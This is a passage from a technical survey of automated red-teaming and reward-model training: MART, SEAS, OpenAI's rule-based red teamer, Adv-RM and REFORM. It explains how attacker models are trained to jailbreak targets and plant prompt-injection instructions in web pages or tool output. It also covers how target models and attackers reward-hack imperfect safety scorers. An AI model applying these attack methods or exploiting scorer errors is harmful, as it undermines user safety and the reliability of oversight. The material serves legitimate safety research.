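Ge and colleagues measured violations with the same safety scorer, counting any answer that scored below 0.5 as unsafe. They tested on 752 prompts of their own (SafeEval) and 2,312 adversarial prompts from Anthropic. People also graded the original model and the final one.

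| Violation rate | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeEval, safety scorer | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| SafeEval, people | 17.2% | | | | 8.0% |
| Anthropic prompts, safety scorer | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Anthropic prompts, people | 12.1% | | | | 4.9% |
| Attacker's new prompts, safety scorer | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

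They stopped after four rounds because successful attacks had become too rare to supply enough training data. (Rarer successes also mean that more of the scorer's flags are false.)

The scorer and the people ranked five models in the same order, from least to most safe: the untreated LLaMA model, MART, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat. But the violation rate on SafeEval fell by 85% when measured by the scorer and by about 54% when judged by people.

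If the scorer and the people graded the same answers, and the people were right, the totals also limit how often the scorer could have been wrong. Before training, the scorer flagged 14.2 percentage points more answers than people did, so it wrongly flagged at least 17% of the harmless ones. After training, it flagged 4.8% of all answers, so it wrongly flagged at most about 5% of the harmless ones. It also missed at least 40% of the harmful answers that remained. The scorer had not changed, but its false-positive rate had fallen by more than a factor of three, so its results exaggerated the improvement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes the general point that two models that are equally easy to break will usually get different attack success rates if the judge's error rates differ between them.

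One explanation is reward hacking, in which MART taught the target to write in a style the scorer rates highly. Another is that the scorer may be more lenient towards polished answers in general. It also undercounted violations by ChatGPT on SafeEval, at 2.9% against 5.7% for people, and Ge and colleagues had not trained ChatGPT on answers this scorer selected.

The helpfulness results are weaker evidence, partly because the scorer that produced them had also selected the training data. The score fell by 3% to 4% between the first and fourth rounds on 480 everyday questions, and it barely changed on AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions. The questions covered subjects such as education and relationships, so they would not show whether the model had started refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words.

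### What MART could not test

Ge and colleagues varied the attacker and the cut-offs but not the quality of the scorers. When they showed the attacker examples of successful prompts instead of training it on them, it found fewer violations and the target's safety improved least.

Changing the cut-offs had little effect, and more training data did not always give a better model. This suggests the exact cut-offs were not critical, but a better scorer might still have helped. If the safety scorer gives some kind of harmful answer 0.95, none of the cut-offs MART tested (0.4 to 0.9) would remove it, and the same scorer would then count the result as safe. To find out how much the scorer limited MART, researchers would have to repeat the loop with better and worse scorers and have people grade the final models.

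### Multiplying the scores

Later work at OpenAI kept the two scorers but dropped the cut-offs. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method used for GPT-5, in which the reward in reinforcement learning is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Under this formula, MART's tax answer would get a reward of 0.77 and the blunt refusal 0.25. A small scoring error also does less damage. Moving s from 0.79 to 0.81 barely changes the reward, but it can decide whether MART keeps an answer. A large error is still serious, because missing the harm in the tax-evasion answer would raise its reward from 0.08 to 0.68.

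OpenAI's helpfulness scorer also gives credit for explaining a refusal well or offering a safe alternative, so the target can earn a high reward without complying. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's safety policy, so their ratings were a fairly independent check. But the comparison tested the whole method, so it can't show how much of the gain came from multiplying the scores.

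### SEAS: training on pairs

MART became a baseline for later loops, including *MTSA* (2025), which attacks over several turns of conversation, while *MAGIC* trains the attacker and target together by reinforcement learning. A closer relative is the loop that Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, built at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the Chinese company Meituan. It has three stages:

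1. **Initialization.** Diao and colleagues fine-tune one copy of Llama-3-8B on 16,000 malicious prompts to make the attacker, and another on about 101,000 ordinary examples to make the target.
2. **Attack.** From each of 5,000 inputs, the attacker writes five prompts, and the target answers each prompt five times. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labels the 125,000 answers safe or unsafe.
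3. **Adversarial optimization.** Both models train on pairs by direct preference optimisation. The attacker learns to favour a prompt that worked over one that failed, and the target learns to favour a safe answer over an unsafe answer to the same prompt.

The second and third stages then repeat. The target's loss is closely related to the ReGap measure from the previous section:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\text{ReGap}(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}}$$

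Here y⁺ is the answer that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe, y⁻ is the one it labelled unsafe, β is a constant, and the reference model is the target from the previous round. An attack that gets an unsafe answer from the target can now be used directly to train the target to be safer, provided at least one of the five answers is safe.

When the scorer wrongly flags a good answer, MART would discard it, but SEAS can train the target model against it. If Llama Guard 2 flags a helpful answer to a harmless question and passes a refusal, training on that pair encourages over-refusal. SEAS has no helpfulness scorer to prevent this, and instead mixes 2,000 safety pairs with 7,000 or 14,000 pairs of general data in each round.

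| Attack success rate in SEAS | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAS test prompts | 62.2% | 21.4% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| BeaverTails prompts | 24.9% | 7.1% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Anthropic red-team prompts | 20.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Original attacker | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker from the same round | 54.9% | 59.0% | 51.5% | 74.0% |

The target became much better at resisting fixed attacks, but the newest attacker succeeded more often at the end than the original one had at the start. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, in both roles, the newest attacker's success rate instead fell from 32.9% to 1.1%. Both experiments used Llama Guard 2 as the scorer, so something besides the choice of scorer affected the outcome.

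It is hard to know how many of the 74% were real successes. Diao and colleagues name no second classifier for measuring attack success, so Llama Guard 2 apparently both selected the training data and measured the results. They also report no human check. After three rounds of training on Llama Guard 2's classifications, the attacker could have learned to produce prompts that were wrongly counted as successes. Its prompts also scored 66% against GPT-4, which suggests that they did not rely on a weakness specific to one target model, but this figure appears to depend on the same classifier.

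### How good was Llama Guard 2?

In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 2 had an F1 score of 0.915 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) and wrongly flagged 4% of safe answers. It missed 4% of harmful answers about violent crime, but 26% of those about weapons of mass destruction and 28% of those about self-harm. A target model trained on data chosen by such a scorer could therefore keep more of its weaknesses in some subjects than in others.

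Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *WildGuard* that the classifier's F1 score was 78.2% for answers to direct prompts but 47.9% for answers to adversarial ones. About 98% of the prompts in the SEAS dataset use a jailbreak style, so Diao and colleagues relied on the classifier where it was probably weakest. Rao and colleagues were presenting a competing classifier and used their own definition of harm. This may have lowered both scores, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between them.

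They also compared classifiers on the same language model and attacks, which neither MART nor SEAS does. Without a filter, 79.8% of jailbreaks worked on Tulu 2, an open chat model. Filtering prompts and answers with Llama Guard 2 reduced this to 53.1%, and filtering with WildGuard reduced it to 2.4%. The classifiers were blocking text during use, not selecting training data, and WildGuard had the advantage of training on similar jailbreaks. Still, a difference this large makes it plausible that a better scorer would also have given SEAS much cleaner data.

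Grading answers to jailbreaks remains difficult. The evaluator in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) rated 16.4% of hazardous answers safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, the best balance among the combinations its developers tested.

### The effect of the training method

Diao and colleagues report that SEAS outperformed MART, with an attack success rate of 21.4% after one round, compared with 67.9% for MART. However, the figures labelled "MART" are identical to those for a version of SEAS that used supervised fine-tuning on the same data, so the comparison doesn't test MART's reward models or its two-score filter.

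The training method, as well as the scorer, limited the results. With the same data and labels, direct preference optimisation cut attack success from 62.2% to 21.4% in one round, while supervised fine-tuning left it slightly higher. After two rounds, the rates were 11.0% with direct preference optimisation and 32.9% with supervised fine-tuning. Training against the bad answers seems to have helped a great deal, even though an unreliable scorer selected them.

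This did not cause the over-refusal that wrongly labelled pairs might have caused. Diao and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade refusals, so the check did not depend on Llama Guard 2. On XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals stayed roughly stable. On 300 harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, the target refused fewer after each round.

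## OpenAI's 2024 red teamer: a separate grading rule for each attack goal

MART and SEAS judged every answer by the same standard, regardless of the attack's goal. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) gave each attack goal its own grading rule. They did this because an attacker trained against one general classifier tends to repeat the few attacks that score well, and because no general classifier can grade the answers to some attacks.

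Indirect prompt injection is an attack of the second kind. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or other outside text that the target reads while working for a user. The instructions might tell the target to add a link or answer like a pirate. A classifier given only the answer can't determine whether the link is a problem, because another user might have asked for one.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

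A plain success score does not reward the attacker for finding a second kind of attack, so training tends to settle on whatever works first. The "invisible" questions that Perez and colleagues found were an early example. When *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) removed the reward for variety, the attacker produced a very narrow set of prompts, including one that mostly repeated the words "would you".

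*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the narrowing during training. The attacker got a reward of 1 if a fixed classifier counted its attack as a success and 0 otherwise. Tava converted the attacks to embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and measured how far apart the attacks on each goal were. After 24 updates, the spread in three runs had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original value. Over the same period, the success rate of first attempts against the original target rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Hypothetical and fictional framings grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late.

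Part of this loss came from the attacks getting longer, since longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When attacks of similar length were compared, the share of the spread that was retained rose to about 70%. Nobody checked the successes by hand, so some may be answers to hypothetical questions that the classifier wrongly flagged.

One remedy is a curiosity reward, which pays the attacker for novelty. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), the attacker maximises the average of

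$$R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Here x is the attack, y is the target's answer, z is the text that prompts the attacker, and R is a classifier's toxicity score. The second term is the usual KL penalty, and the third rewards randomness. The two B terms reward attacks that differ from earlier ones. One measures the difference in word sequences, and the other measures it in embeddings.

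The curiosity reward made attacks more varied and, against two instruction-following models, more successful. Hong and colleagues then found 196 prompts to which Llama 2-Chat supposedly gave toxic replies. However, the four replies printed in the main text are polite, if odd. One reply, that children cannot provide any form of support to a parent, received a toxicity probability of 85% from the classifier. These look like false successes, and a novelty bonus can make that problem worse by rewarding the attacker for finding many different ways to mislead the classifier.

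### How OpenAI's attacker works

First, a language model writes a list of goals, each with a criterion for checking it. One of the paper's examples pairs the goal "say you have won a car" with the criterion "mentions winning a car". For jailbreaks, the model turns existing harmful requests into goals with criteria, following instructions to make each criterion specific to its request. A question about embezzlement gets the criterion "explains in detail how to embezzle money", not something as broad as explaining a crime.

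Each criterion then becomes a yes/no question for an LLM judge, and the judge's probability of answering "yes" is the rule-based reward. For prompt injection, this is the whole success reward. For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues average it with the score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful content:

$$R_{\text{success}} = 0.5\,R_{\text{rule}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{moderation}}$$

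The full reward multiplies this by three other terms:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The example term keeps an attack close to a sample attack for its goal, so attacks for different goals don't all converge on one prompt. The length term discourages padding, an easy way for the attacker to make its prompts look different.

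The diversity term depends on multi-step reinforcement learning, in which the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt, the attacker is told whether the attack worked and is asked for a different one. From the second attempt on, the diversity term is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt, with some rescaling. Because the reward terms are multiplied together, a successful attack receives little reward if it repeats an earlier one.

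Two attacks can concern different subjects and still use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column. To compare the tricks alone, Beutel and colleagues remove the part of each attack's embedding φ(p) that reflects its goal:

$$\phi_{\text{style}}(p) = \phi(p) - \phi(p)P$$

P projects an embedding onto the space spanned by the embeddings of the goals' sample attacks. Subtracting this projection from the embedding leaves a remainder that mostly describes style, and one version of the method calculates diversity from it.

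### The jailbreak experiment

The attacker was a model about the size of GPT-3.5 with no safety training, and the target was GPT-4 Turbo. The goals came from Anthropic's harmlessness data, a public collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. Beutel and colleagues used 5,000 examples for training and 654 for testing, with ten attempts per test goal. They counted an attack as successful if the Moderation API scored the answer above 0.5 in any category.

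They also reported how often the answer met the rule for the assigned goal. In the table below, higher diversity means more varied attacks.

| Attacker | Success by Moderation API | Success by the goal's rule | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 1% | Not reported | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
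| Rules and sample attacks, single step | 89% | 15% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Multi-step | 86% | 3% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step, style version | 79% | 3% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Plain reinforcement learning more or less found one prompt. The attacker produced exactly the same request, for how to stage a fake ransomware attack for a crime film, whether the goal was to make the target justify running someone over or to stir up drama between people. The curiosity attacker's success varied widely between runs, and the attacks printed in the paper are near-identical strings of joined words that begin with "safecrack". Beutel and colleagues used the settings that Hong and colleagues had suggested, but the best weight for novelty can depend on the task, so more tuning might have improved the results.

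The Moderation API column can't show which attacker was best at breaking GPT-4 Turbo. Plain reinforcement learning used the Moderation API as its only success reward, so its 96% mainly measures how well the attacker learned to raise that score. The API supplied half the success reward for OpenAI's own methods, and the curiosity and diversity terms didn't count towards the result, so the comparison favours the plain baseline. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers could succeed by exploiting the grader.

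The rules provide a second measure of success, and every attacker scored poorly on it. If both success columns describe the same attacks, at least 83% of the single-step method's successes and about 96% of the multi-step methods' missed the assigned goal. Some of those answers may still have been harmful, since a target can break a safety policy while answering a different question.

Averaging the two scores helps explain why the attackers mostly ignored the rules. Suppose an all-purpose prompt gets 0.9 from the Moderation API and 0 from the rule, while a prompt aimed at the assigned goal gets 0.4 and 0.3. The all-purpose prompt averages 0.45 and the other 0.35. Multiplying the scores would give 0 and 0.12, so the attacker would have to pursue the goal to get any reward. But multiplying would also leave the attacker with almost no reward to learn from at the start, when hardly any attack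 succeeds.

In another test, with one run per setting, the separate grading rules increased diversity only a little unless Beutel and colleagues also rewarded similarity to the sample attacks. So most of the single-step method's extra diversity probably came from the sample attacks rather than the rules.

### The prompt-injection experiment

The rules had a larger effect on prompt injection, where there was no general classifier for the attacker to satisfy instead of the rules. Beutel and colleagues trained on 4,664 examples with the attack hidden in a web page, then tested on 1,102 examples with the attack hidden in data returned by a software tool. The goals included adding a link or an image, repeating a phrase and answering an unrelated question.

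Without training, 2% of attacks succeeded. Single-step training raised the success rate to 32%, multi-step training to 42%, and the style version to 35%. Overall diversity barely fell, from 0.23 to between 0.20 and 0.21. Style diversity fell from 0.78 to 0.56 with single-step training and 0.50 with multi-step training, but only to 0.62 with the style version.

This is the paper's best evidence for separate rules, because they made it possible to train an attacker that a general classifier could not have rewarded. But the same kind of rule measured the results, so the problem of shared errors remains. The test goals were new, which prevented the attacker from exploiting a flaw in one particular rule, but a flaw common to many rules could still inflate the success rate. For example, a target that warns the user about a hidden message promising a free car still meets the criterion "mentions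 winning a car". Criteria about exact links or images are more reliable because simple software could check them.

Beutel and colleagues did not retrain GPT-4 Turbo on the attacks, so they could not measure whether better grading made it safer. (OpenAI's 2026 successor, GPT-Red, attacks a target that keeps improving.)

### Does variety help repair the target?

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, fine-tuned a target on the attacks that different methods found. Their own attacker learns to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack scores 0.9 and another 0.6, plain reinforcement learning tends to settle on the first, while this attacker uses them in a ratio of three to two. *DiveR-CT* (2024) has a similar aim but relaxes the requirement to maximize the unsafe score, leaving more room for novel attacks.

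With Llama Guard 3 as the scorer, plain reinforcement learning succeeded on 91.7% of 1,024 attempts but found only 3 distinct attacks. With an added curiosity reward, it succeeded on 36.8% and found 4. An earlier proportional method found about 18 distinct attacks, and the new one found 134, both with success rates above 90%.

After Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned the target on the earlier method's attacks, 22.5% of the new method's attacks still worked. When they fine-tuned it on the new method's attacks, only 0.03% of the earlier method's attacks worked. The new method's more varied attacks evidently gave broader protection, at least according to Llama Guard 3, which had also supplied the reward for training both attackers.

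In the same experiments, a scoring error kept an attacker from finding any successful attacks. The classifier gave some meaningless text a toxicity score of 0.2 to 0.3, and the attacker, which was rewarded with the raw score, converged on gibberish. Kwon and colleagues kept the classifier but gave zero reward to prompts containing very improbable words. The attacker then found 108 distinct successful attacks, so this flaw in the reward had been the bottleneck.

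### Rule-based rewards for the target

OpenAI had first used rule-based rewards to train the target, not the attacker. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, begin with a written policy that says whether the target should comply with a request, refuse it briefly or refuse it with sympathy. They break the policy into propositions, which are simple statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology or judgmental language. An LLM grader estimates the probability φᵢ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

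$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights w, Mu and colleagues generate four answers to each safety prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The policy determines their order, so nobody has to rank them by hand. For each pair, training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

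which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point. Suppose the helpfulness model scores a judgmental refusal 0.3 points above a polite one. The loss is 1.3, and a weight of −1.3 on "judgmental" removes it if the grader is certain which refusal is judgmental. With only about 20 weights for each type of response, fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues used only 518 human-labelled answers to improve the grader's instructions. For comparison, they trained a conventional reward model on human ratings of four answers to each of several thousand safety prompts. Researchers then graded answers without knowing which model had written them.

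| Reward used to train the target | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules prevented most of the over-refusal caused by the human ratings, but the rule-trained model was somewhat less safe. On unsafe prompts from real conversations, Llama Guard 2 rated 95.2% of the rule-trained model's answers safe, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on human ratings.

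The first reward model built from the human ratings had been much worse. The target trained on it refused every harmless request in the test. Mu and colleagues traced this to the rating data, where only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal marked as a bad answer. Safety ratings made up just 1% of the reward model's data, but they were enough to make it score refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues had to add more refusals marked as bad to the data and train again. With rules, developers can penalise such refusals directly.

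Grader quality also mattered. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the labelled propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%. In training, larger graders reduced over-refusal but left safety about the same, so a test of safety alone would not have shown most of the benefit. Beutel and colleagues report no comparable accuracy figure for their thousands of automatically written rules.

### When written criteria work better than a reward model

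Written criteria work best when people can state what they want and a grader can check it. They also suit policies that change often. Mu and colleagues expect them to work less well for subjective tasks such as writing a good essay, where a learned reward model can learn qualities that are hard to describe.

Tests outside safety mostly fit this pattern. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares training on a separate checklist for each instruction with training on two leading reward models. Checklists raised the average score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 77.3 to 78.6, while both reward models lowered it to 76.0. But on AlpacaEval, which covers more general requests, one reward model beat the checklists by a large margin. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also finds that criteria written for each prompt work better than asking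 a judge for an overall rating.

A weak judge can cancel these advantages. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, then checked the training judge's decisions against three stronger judges. On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria before training. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its gain after an early peak, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

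In some errors, the judge credited an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. In red-teaming, the second mistake would reward an attack that pursued a related goal instead of the assigned one. Averaging repeated scores from the judge would not necessarily help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and averaging removes only the noise.

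Even an accurate judge can't penalise a fault that the criteria leave out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the trained model when they used the written criteria, but preferred the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate and less concise. The checklist researchers had a similar problem when their models began writing overviews instead of answers. They then required in every checklist that the response address the request directly.

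Other researchers try to make incomplete or faulty criteria harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step and gets the best results when it ignores 30% to 50% of them. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins.

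## Adv-RM and REFORM: attacking the reward model to improve it

Most of the methods so far attack the language model and assume the reward model's scores are correct. Developers can also attack the reward model, by searching for answers that it misjudges and adding them to its training data. But it is hard to tell when the reward model is wrong about an answer no person has checked. Adv-RM uses a second reward model to recognise bad answers, while REFORM uses language models trained to write good or bad answers on purpose.

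### How Adv-RM finds and corrects errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe Adv-RM, which they developed at Nvidia and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The attacker in this method writes answers instead of prompts. Reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that one reward model, R₁, scores highly and another, R₂, scores low. R₁ is the model under attack. The attacker's objective is

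$$\max_{\pi_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

where T(x) is the average score R₁ gives to an ordinary language model's answers to prompt x. The constant λ sets how much a low score from R₂ counts. Bukharin and colleagues put both reward models on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then tried λ at 8, 10 and 12. An answer that fails the condition earns only R₁ − 25, which is normally less than any answer that meets it. (The appendix gives the constant as −25, but subtracting that would reward failure.)

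Rewarding the largest difference between the two scores would be simpler, but the scores can also differ on a good answer that both reward models rate highly. The invented scores below, with λ = 10 and T = 0, show how the weighting handles this case.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Difference | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, though R₁ rates it higher | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −16.0 |
| Nonsense that only R₁ likes | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
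| Nonsense that neither likes | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | −26.0 |
| Harmful, but both rate it highly | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | −18.0 |

The plain difference would favour the excellent answer, while the weighted reward favours the nonsense that R₁ overrates. In Bukharin and colleagues' tests, weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success from 93% to 16%, and dropping the condition on R₁ cut it to zero. In the last row, both reward models miss the same harm, and the attacker loses reward for finding it. This is a serious weakness for safety work because training steers the search away from errors the two models share.

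Bukharin and colleagues then keep the answers that R₁ scores above T(x) and for which R₁ − λR₂ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Each one becomes the rejected answer in a preference pair. The chosen answer is an ordinary answer to the same prompt that R₁ scores above average, and nobody labels either answer by hand. R₁ currently ranks these pairs in the wrong order, so they produce a large pairwise loss.

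The researchers add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and train a new reward model from scratch. They then attack the new model and repeat the process. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, probably because the attacks resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

### How often the attacks worked

Bukharin and colleagues first used a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality, much as in the gold-reward experiments. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on its labels, changing only the random order of the data. An attack succeeded if R₁ scored the answer above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and 100% of new ones. A language model deliberately trained for too long against R₁ succeeded on 1% of the new prompts.

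They also attacked three public reward models that had scored well on RewardBench. Four people compared 50 pairs of answers per method without knowing which method had produced them, and two language models judged larger samples.

| Reward model attacked | Adv-RM, people | Overtrained language model, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 20% | 99% | 99% |
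| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 24% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 18% | 76% | 82% |

Adv-RM exposed surprisingly crude flaws in the reward models. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. As a judge, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron, while people confirmed 83%. This gap may partly come from the rule that an LLM judge had to prefer the same answer in both orders, but Bukharin and colleagues also suspect that the attacks fooled the judges. A developer who checked Llama-Nemotron only with Llama 405B would have missed most of the successful attacks.

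Bukharin and colleagues tested the repair on 8-billion-parameter reward models, including ones trained on HelpSteer2, a public set of human preferences, but not on these three public models. They report that the attack no longer succeeded after two rounds of retraining. This is a large improvement against Adv-RM, but the attacker may have reached the limit of what it could find. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a similar contest to improve reward models that grade reasoning step by step, and its attacker moved on to subtler errors as training continued. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces and later took a simple average of probabilities that should have been weighted.

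### The effect on later training

The retrained reward model made reinforcement learning more stable. On HelpSteer2, the language model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model, according to separate judge models. Adv-RM also did better than averaging several reward models and better than RRM, which adds unrelated answers to the training data as bad examples. RRM came closest, and developers could combine it with Adv-RM.

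In the experiment with a gold model, repairing the reward model raised the best true reward only slightly. Ordinary training peaked after about 50 steps and then got worse, while training with the repaired reward model declined little. The repair therefore mainly helps developers who cannot tell when to stop training, which is common because there is no gold score outside an experiment.

These results concern general answer quality. The repaired reward model's overall RewardBench score rose from 83.3 to 84.0, while its safety score fell from 85.4 to 85.1. Bukharin and colleagues used RewardBench to choose among versions of their models, so small differences mean little. They report no test of whether the final language model became safer or refused fewer harmless requests.

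### When disagreement is a warning sign

Adv-RM treats disagreement between reward models as a sign that an answer is bad. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against the gold model. For ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05). For the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much greater, the correlation was −0.70. Large disagreements are therefore worth investigating, but small ones are mostly noise, so subtracting them from the reward throughout training, as some developers do, may not help much.

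Agreement is harder to interpret. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, divide each scorer's error into a part c that all J scorers share and a part u that is independent for each scorer. If disagreement is the variance of the scores around their average, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

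The shared error c appears in the formula on the left but not in the one on the right. If two reward models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are fully independent, the average has an error variance of 0.5 and the expected disagreement is also 0.5. If 0.9 of the variance is shared, the average's error variance rises to 0.95 while the expected disagreement falls to 0.05, so the scores look more trustworthy even though they are less reliable.

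Afrin and Shihab prove that raising the true quality of an answer and lowering the shared error by the same amount leaves every score unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can separate the two. Developers need outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer.

Reward models often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models resist reward hacking better than single ones, especially when the members were pretrained separately. But language models still learned to exploit the errors that every member made, for instance by overusing formulaic answer formats. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, flattery and overconfidence persist. If two reward models both favor confident answers, comparing their scores would not alert a developer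 to a dangerous answer that is stated confidently.

Scorers with different information are probably less likely to share their errors. For example, Mahmoud and colleagues found that disagreement between judges with and without the written criteria coincided with a real fall in quality. The two reward models in Adv-RM's gold-model experiment differed only in the order of their training data, yet the attack still worked almost every time. This suggests that many reward-model errors arise by chance in a single training run. Such errors are the easiest to find by comparing models, and averaging several models would also reduce them.

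### How REFORM finds errors in both directions

Pathmanathan and Huang's *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) introduces REFORM, which doesn't use a second reward model. It starts with human preference pairs and searches for new versions of the answers that the reward model ranks in the wrong order. It can find both good answers that score too low and bad answers that score too high.

To find a good answer with a low score, REFORM uses a language model that Pathmanathan and Huang have trained on the human preferences. This model writes the answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). At each step:

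1. The language model proposes its five most likely next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the unfinished answer with each of the five added.
3. REFORM favours a token that lowers the score but is still likely under the language model.

In symbols, with v the candidate token and y the answer so far, it favours high values of

$$-\,r(x, y v) + \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y)$$

The constant α controls how strongly the search favours fluent text. The paper prints the second term with the opposite sign, which would favour unlikely tokens, but its code favours likely ones. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM removes the minus sign before r and uses a language model trained on the same preferences with the labels reversed.

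The reward model learned to score complete answers, so its scores for unfinished ones are only approximate. Pathmanathan and Huang considered at most five tokens per step because raising the limit to ten made the text less readable, although it turned up more overrated bad answers. They compared REFORM with random rewriting and with asking a large language model to change particular attributes of an answer. Those simpler methods also found bad answers that scored too high, but did poorly at finding good answers that scored too low.

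REFORM applies the search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model ranks correctly with most confidence. Pathmanathan and Huang chose these pairs because their earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence training. If a new good answer scores below the original bad one, REFORM adds the two as a new training pair, with the good answer marked as chosen. If a new bad answer scores above the original good one, it adds those two as a pair, with the bad answer marked as rejected. The researchers then retrain the reward model on the old and new pairs.

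The original reward model failed badly in one case, scoring two harmful answers above a refusal. A user asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank. Both answers in the original pair gave advice on doing so, and the reward model scored them 3.3 and 2.1. REFORM generated a refusal, with odd capitals and misspellings, that scored −1.2. The new pair ranks this refusal above a harmful answer, which is the order a safety scorer should learn.

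### REFORM's results on safety data

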